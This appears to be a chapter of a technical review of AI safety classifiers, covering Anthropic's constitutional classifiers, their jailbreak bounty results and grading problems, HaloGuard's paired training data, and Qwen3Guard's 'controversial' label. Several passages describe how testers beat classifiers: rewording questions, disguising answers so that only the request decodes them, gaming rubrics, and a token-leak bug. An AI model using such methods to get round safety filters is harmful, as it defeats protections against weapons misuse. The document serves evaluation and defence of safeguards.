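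The best reports mostly relied on rewording the questions to look harmless and on long answers that exploited the grading. If such an answer helps a reader as much as an answer to the original question would, it is a bypass, and the classifier has missed something harmful. If the rewording has turned the question into one about ordinary chemistry, the classifier was right to permit the answer, which scored points on the rubric because ordinary and harmful chemistry share many terms.

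Sharma and colleagues favour the second interpretation, that the testers had attacked the grading more than the classifiers. They believe many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than those from a model without safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but one result supports it. When the team gave a random sample of the testers' prompts to a model without safeguards, only about 16 percent of its answers counted as successes. The model had not been trained to refuse, so many of the prompts probably no longer contained the original question. But the sample included failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the result can't show what happened in the best reports.

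An answer can also comply with the constitution and still help somebody make a weapon, which means the definition is too narrow. A rubric score can't distinguish this from the other two possibilities. Chemists could, in a blind comparison of answers to the reworded questions and unguarded answers to the originals. If they found a permitted answer as useful as an unguarded one, the developers would need to revise the constitution.

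The pass mark of half the unguarded score involves a further judgement, about how much harm a partial answer can do. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a long technical process. They assume that someone completes a stage 95 percent of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50 percent of the time with half the detail. Their most successful tester, on a generous estimate, would get full detail for 60 percent of the stages and half the detail for the rest. The average chance of completing a stage is then

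0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If the chance of completing each stage falls from 95 to 77 percent, the chance of completing all 50 stages of a process falls from about 8 percent to about two in a million. With only five stages, it falls from 77 to 27 percent, which is far less reassuring. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, whereas a real person who fails at one can ask again. Sharma and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

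Anthropic changed the grading for its chemical classifier. It excluded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from an unguarded model, and had a grader confirm that each answer addressed the original question. This deals with much of the problem of reworded questions. Anthropic also required answers to cover only a quarter of the rubric topics, a lower share than before. By this standard, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic. But the test used a fixed set of attacks that software had assembled, and nobody adapted them in response to the classifier.

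### Reading the answer with its question

Later attacks on the design got further. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack a system with separate input and output classifiers, and four of the resulting jailbreaks worked on every question at the half-score standard. Some attacks disguised the answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. The constitution covered the content, but a classifier that read only the answer could not recognise it. Giving the classifier both the request and the answer helped, which a wider definition would not have done.

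Attackers who used these disguises were more likely to get wrong answers. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two such techniques on a set of GPQA questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. A rubric that awards points for mentioning the right topics may not reflect this loss of accuracy.

The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that succeeded on more than five of the target questions. The threshold for success is again half the unguarded score.

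| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

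Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent, so much of the apparent improvement came before the new architecture. The clearest gain is in computation, since the last design needs only 3.5 percent of the extra computation that the first one did.

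The two-stage design without a probe had already brought the figure down to 27.8 percent. The rest of the saving came with the probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations the model produces anyway while writing its answer. It passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores then decided whether to refuse:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

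The probe was trained on labels that apply to a whole exchange, but it scores answers before they are finished. Two answers can begin with the same harmless paragraph even if only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 percent for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the parts of an answer with the highest harm scores, so the probe could rate the opening as harmless without much penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training, to prevent one alarming word from causing an entire answer to be classified as harmful.

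Combining the two classifiers worked better than using either alone because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

### Changing the constitution in service

In August 2026 Anthropic applied the lesson about permitted topics to Claude Fable 5, which had launched with nearly all biology blocked. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85 percent fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, but requests for dual-use work in fields such as toxicology and virology still go to the weaker model.

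Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests but published no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the longer list of exclusions lets more harmful requests through. It also gave no figure for chemistry, although Axios had listed certain chemistry requests among those Fable 5 handed over at launch.

How much Anthropic blocks also depends on the model's abilities and on who is using it. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 doesn't hand chemistry and biology questions to a weaker model, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Two Anthropic models can therefore treat the same question differently, even if the company's view of what counts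 as a weapon hasn't changed.

Some failures arise outside the constitution. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for contractors for 11 months. A smaller fault affected the test of the prototype. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues traced to an error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. They recommend testing the software around a classifier as thoroughly as the classifier itself.

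## HaloGuard and the use of finer categories

Anthropic's published constitution covers only chemical weapons. HaloGuard 1.0, released in July 2026, applies the same method to many kinds of harm at once. Its developer, Astroware, is a security startup that builds guard models and runs a platform for attacking them. Nearly all the figures on HaloGuard come from Astroware. The classifier judges requests, not answers. Anyone can download it in two sizes, with 0.8 billion or 4 billion parameters.

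Earlier open classifiers had roughly 9 to 14 categories. Astroware wrote 46 policies and divided them into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Many subcategories describe something harmless. Seventeen policies cover ordinary subjects such as programming and cooking. The other 29 cover harms, and each also lists permitted requests that come close to the harm. In the violence policy that Astroware published as an example, 15 of the 32 subcategories are harmless.

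Language models use the subcategories to write the training examples, but the classifier doesn't use them when it runs. The sample code in Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, the documentation for the larger model, gives the classifier short definitions of "safe" and "unsafe" and a list of 29 category names. The classifier returns a verdict and, for unsafe requests, one category.

### From a subcategory to a pair of examples

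Suppose, to invent a mild case, that one subcategory is picking locks to burgle homes. Astroware's method would then work roughly as follows:

1. The policy describes the harm and lists words that it shares with innocent requests, such as "pick" and "deadbolt". It also names the legitimate subjects that a classifier could most easily confuse with it, such as police work on burglaries.
2. Software finds real prompts on similar subjects, so that the language model can imitate how people write.
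3. The model writes a harmful request and a harmless twin together. The harmful one might ask how to pick the lock on a neighbour's back door while they are away. The twin might ask how police can tell that a burglar picked the lock on a back door.
4. Software disguises some examples, for instance as role-play or computer code. It uses the same disguises for harmful and harmless examples, so a disguise doesn't give away the label.
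5. Another model checks the examples against the policy and rewrites those that have drifted. A harmless twin that offers practical help to burglars would fail this check.

The twin keeps the topic and most of the vocabulary but has one of nine legitimate purposes, which include history, law, journalism and detecting crime. Both twins and all their translations go into the same dataset, either training or test. If Astroware split them up, the classifier might do well on the test by recognising a familiar topic.

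The twins make keywords poor predictors of the label. If 90 of 100 training prompts about picking locks come from would-be burglars, a classifier that flags every mention of lock-picking is right 90 percent of the time, so it can score well without learning anything subtler. Once each of the 90 has a harmless twin, the same rule is right for only 90 of 190 prompts, or 47 percent. To do better, the classifier has to use another difference between the two groups, and the main one left is what the user wants.

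What a model learns from twins depends on what they have in common. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba, also learned from pairs. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the example of a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. That pair teaches the model that "make" is harmless, but "bomb" remains a reliable sign of harm. HaloGuard's harmless twin of the bomb question would also mention bombs, so the model could not rely on that word to tell them apart.

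However, the method could create new shortcuts. Astroware has each harmless twin refer to several real laws, court cases, agencies or events, so a classifier might learn that such references indicate a safe request. Astroware tries to prevent this by adding educational pretexts to harmful examples too. Twins also can't help when a burglar and someone locked out of their own house type the same question. Astroware hasn't reported results for a version trained without the twins, so it isn't clear how much they contribute to HaloGuard's performance.

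### Seven benchmarks

Astroware tested HaloGuard on seven public sets of labelled prompts. The small model had an average F1 of 90.9, wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of harmless prompts and missed 9.5 percent of harmful ones. The larger model averaged about 92 (Astroware gives both 92.0 and 92.1), but its error rates are uncertain because Astroware reports false positives of both 3.5 and 4.7 percent, and misses of both 9.6 and 7.7 percent. If the first figure in each pair is right, the larger model has fewer false positives than the small one and misses about as many harmful prompts. If the second is right, it misses fewer but has slightly more false positives. Astroware notes the conflict over false positives in its documentation but doesn't resolve it.

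The table compares HaloGuard with the largest Qwen3Guard model, which has a third label, "controversial", for doubtful prompts. Its strict mode counts these prompts as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe.

| Benchmark (F1) | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | HaloGuard, small | HaloGuard, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| OpenAI's public test data | 68.8 | 81.3 | 83.7 | 87.4 |
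| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 87.9 | 89.2 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100 | 100 |
| HarmBench | 100 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.9 | 92.1 |

Astroware's comparison includes only Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which the small HaloGuard beats by almost five points. The Qwen team picks the better mode for each benchmark, which gives an average of 90.0 and reduces HaloGuard's lead to less than one point. Picking the mode after seeing the scores gives Qwen3Guard an advantage, but an operator who knows how tolerant their policy is could make the same choice in advance.

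Astroware also took writing styles and some difficult examples from the training portions of four of the benchmarks: ToxicChat, WildGuard and both versions of Aegis. It left out the test portions, but HaloGuard may still have learned how prompts in those collections are phrased. Of the other three benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench are so easy that several older classifiers score above 98, which leaves OpenAI's data as the most informative test. The small HaloGuard scored 83.7 on it, not far above the 82.1 that the Qwen team reports for one version of Google's ShieldGemma, and the larger HaloGuard has a clearer lead.

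The false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts the test includes. In a separate multilingual evaluation, the small model wrongly flagged 22 percent of harmless prompts in English and 68.5 percent in a group of South Asian languages. Astroware attributes the South Asian result to limited training data.

### When the benchmark label is the mistake

Astroware reviewed 1,420 of HaloGuard's apparent errors in English. It judged that the benchmark's label was wrong in 731 cases, the classifier was wrong in 648, and the other 41 were ambiguous. It considered 77 percent of the apparent misses to be mislabelled prompts, but only 3 percent of the apparent false positives. The apparent misses included requests for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", a joke about men and a plan for world domination. Correcting the labels cut the small model's miss rate from 9.5 to 3.1 percent and raised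 its F1 to 95.3.

Most people would probably agree that a plan for world domination is harmless. But the reviewers judged each case by HaloGuard's constitution, which also guided the writing of its training data, so the review can't expose gaps in the constitution. Astroware doesn't say whether the reviewers were people or models, or whether they knew the classifier's verdict.

Some of the disagreements are about definitions. HaloGuard looks for requests for harmful help, so it treats an insult typed at a chatbot as safe. Aegis has categories for profanity and harassment, and Ghosh and colleagues' instructions suggest that annotators consider whether a text makes them uncomfortable. So one person could correctly label the insult unsafe under Aegis, and another could correctly relabel it safe under HaloGuard. The joke about men is open to dispute even under HaloGuard's categories, because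 one of them is "bias_and_stereotyping". *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), a report on an NVIDIA guard model, observes that harm categories have no common standard and that each dataset and guard model defines its own.

These definitions differ enough that switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode lowers its score on Aegis by 15 points and raises it on OpenAI's data by 12. Random labelling mistakes would be unlikely to produce opposite effects, so the Aegis annotators evidently used a stricter definition of harm than OpenAI's did.

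The review also covered only HaloGuard's errors, which biases the corrected figures. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless. At the reported rates, HaloGuard agrees with the label on 905 of the harmful ones, so those would go unreviewed. If 3 percent of those 905 are harmless under the constitution, HaloGuard has wrongly flagged another 27 prompts. Its corrected false positive rate would then be about 6 percent, not the 3.2 percent Astroware reports. Astroware calls its corrections conservative because it hadn't reviewed all the errors, but it doesn't account for this bias.

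A more convincing review would include a random sample of the prompts on which HaloGuard and the benchmark agreed. People outside the company could judge them without seeing either verdict. They would also need to choose a definition, and the best one for an operator is its own policy.

### A third label for doubtful cases

HaloGuard must label every prompt safe or unsafe. A classifier with a third label for doubtful prompts lets the operator choose a stricter filter by treating them as unsafe, or a looser one by treating them as safe. Suppose a classifier marks 200 of 10,000 prompts as doubtful, and 40 of those are harmful. Treating all 200 as unsafe blocks the 40 harmful prompts but also 160 harmless ones. The operator can also send doubtful prompts to a person or a slower classifier.

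NVIDIA's Aegis has a third label, "Needs Caution", which annotators gave to 3,461 items in the first dataset, about 13 percent of the total. The trained models don't use the label, so an operator has to choose between a "permissive" model and a "defensive" one. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a chat assistant for gamers could tolerate more dark humour than a business product.

NVIDIA uses the defensive model to screen requests to its Cosmos video generator, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). But the filter blocks a prompt only if it falls into one of 11 listed categories, which don't include privacy, even though Aegis covers it. The filter is therefore strict about ambiguous violence but lets through even clear privacy violations. An operator needs to check both how the third label is mapped and which categories are active, because these are separate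 settings.

Qwen3Guard still outputs its third label, "controversial", when it runs, so an operator can change what that label maps to without switching models. The model also names a category, so the operator could block controversial prompts about self-harm and allow controversial ones about politics.

The Qwen team had few human examples of controversial content, so it used disagreement between models to find more. It trained two models on half of its data, adding safe examples to make one more permissive and unsafe examples to make the other stricter. Both models then labeled the other half, and the team marked the items on which the models disagreed as controversial. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

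The team also compared a mid-sized Qwen3Guard with a version that had only two labels. The two-label version scored 70.2 on OpenAI's data and 86.1 on Aegis. With the third label, the loose mode reached 80.2 on OpenAI's data and the strict mode reached 90.9 on Aegis. The gain depended on choosing the right mode, since the loose mode scored only 75.3 on Aegis, below the two-label version.

The Aegis label "Needs Caution" and the Qwen label "controversial" describe different kinds of doubt. "Needs Caution" mostly means that information is missing, so a follow-up question to the user might help. "Controversial" means that a prompt lies between a strict reading and a lenient one, and more information about the user may not settle which reading to adopt. The Qwen label can also miss prompts that people would argue about. The strict and permissive models come from the same family and learned from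 the same labels, so they may agree on such a prompt.

Policies seem to differ more on requests than on answers. On Aegis 2.0, the largest Qwen3Guard's two modes are 3.6 points apart for requests and 0.3 for answers. The Qwen team suspects that some benchmarks allow doubtful requests because the model is expected to answer safely, while others block the requests themselves. HaloGuard judges only requests, where the choice of definition matters most.

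HaloGuard also gives a probability that a prompt is unsafe, so operators can define their own range of uncertain cases. For example, they might send prompts that score between 0.3 and 0.7 for review instead of using the default cut-off of 0.50. This would still miss a joke that the operator's policy forbids if the classifier scored it below 0.3.

### What finer categories add, and what they cost

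Finer categories help most with writing training data. A language model asked to write violent requests in general tends to produce a few typical ones, whereas a list of subcategories makes it cover arson, assault and many other kinds of violence.

Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA found some direct evidence that finer categories help. They trained one classifier with 12 core categories and another with nine finer ones added, such as malware and fraud, using the same examples and the same safe or unsafe labels. The finer categories raised average F1 from 0.787 to 0.803, but most of the gain came from one benchmark, XSTest, and the score on OpenAI's data fell from 0.789 to 0.759. Adding descriptions of what each category allows and forbids didn't consistently improve results over listing only the names, and it made training five times slower. The researchers suspect that the underlying model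 already understood the topics from their names. If so, the classifier may be using that existing understanding instead of the written descriptions, as models in other tests have done.

Finer categories also help developers see where a classifier fails. A classifier that catches 95 percent of violent requests may still miss most of those about arson, and a single score for violence would hide this. But the test set has to be large enough to measure each subcategory. HaloGuard's test set has 10,451 examples, an average of fewer than four per subcategory. With so few, a developer can't tell whether a low score reflects a real weakness or chance. The 490 broader categories have about 21 examples each, enough to reveal only severe problems.

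The training data has roughly 160 English examples per subcategory but only about six in each of the 46 other languages. Dividing the categories further leaves fewer examples in each unless Astroware generates more.

More categories also mean more boundaries to define. Fourteen categories form 91 possible pairs, while HaloGuard's 29 form 406. Most pairs, such as animal cruelty and copyright, rarely overlap, but violence, terrorism and weapons overlap a good deal. Confusing two harmful categories does little damage if the operator blocks both. It matters more if the operator treats them differently, for example by blocking terrorism but only logging violence. Ghosh and colleagues told their annotators to use as few categories per item as possible, and even with their much shorter list, the annotators agreed only about 74 percent of the time.

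The work of upkeep is harder to estimate. Training the small HaloGuard takes eight hours on two graphics processors, so retraining takes fairly little compute. Keeping the policies consistent takes more effort than it would with a dozen categories, which one person could keep in mind. If Astroware changes its policy on home-made fireworks, for example, it has to find each subcategory that mentions them, revise the permitted uses, and generate new pairs and translations. It also has to check the real laws and cases in the harmless twins, about 3 percent of which were wrong during development.

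### The risk of publishing the boundaries

A detailed account of what a filter forbids and permits can also help people get round it. Singh, Doshi and colleagues warn that the examples in NVIDIA's training data may help adversaries "infer category boundaries, design jailbreaks," or train models to disguise harmful content. NVIDIA released the data anyway to support open research, but asks people to treat it as sensitive.

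Finer categories probably increase the risk of evasion. An attacker learns almost nothing from the word "violence", but a subcategory listed with its cue words and nearest permitted uses shows where the filter should switch between allowing and blocking. Paired examples reveal even more, because each pair includes one example the filter should block and one it should allow.

However, secrecy protects an open-weight classifier less than a private one. Anyone can download HaloGuard and run as many requests through it as they like to find its weak points by trial and error, and Astroware has no account to suspend. Keeping the subcategories secret would slow that search but not prevent it. A company that runs its classifier privately can limit such probing, so it has more to lose by publishing the details.

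Publication also helps defenders. Without public definitions, Egal and Taskin could not have shown that taxonomies overlook children who disclose abuse. A reasonable compromise is to publish the definitions and permitted uses, which honest users also need, but share the cue words and paired examples only with vetted researchers.

Astroware's other defence is to keep changing the classifier. It runs a weekly contest in which outsiders spend four days attacking an AI agent protected by HaloGuard, and the company then spends three days retraining the classifier on the attacks that worked. This should make knowledge of old weak points less useful, at least against operators who install the updates. Astroware has not yet published results showing that successive versions are harder to attack.
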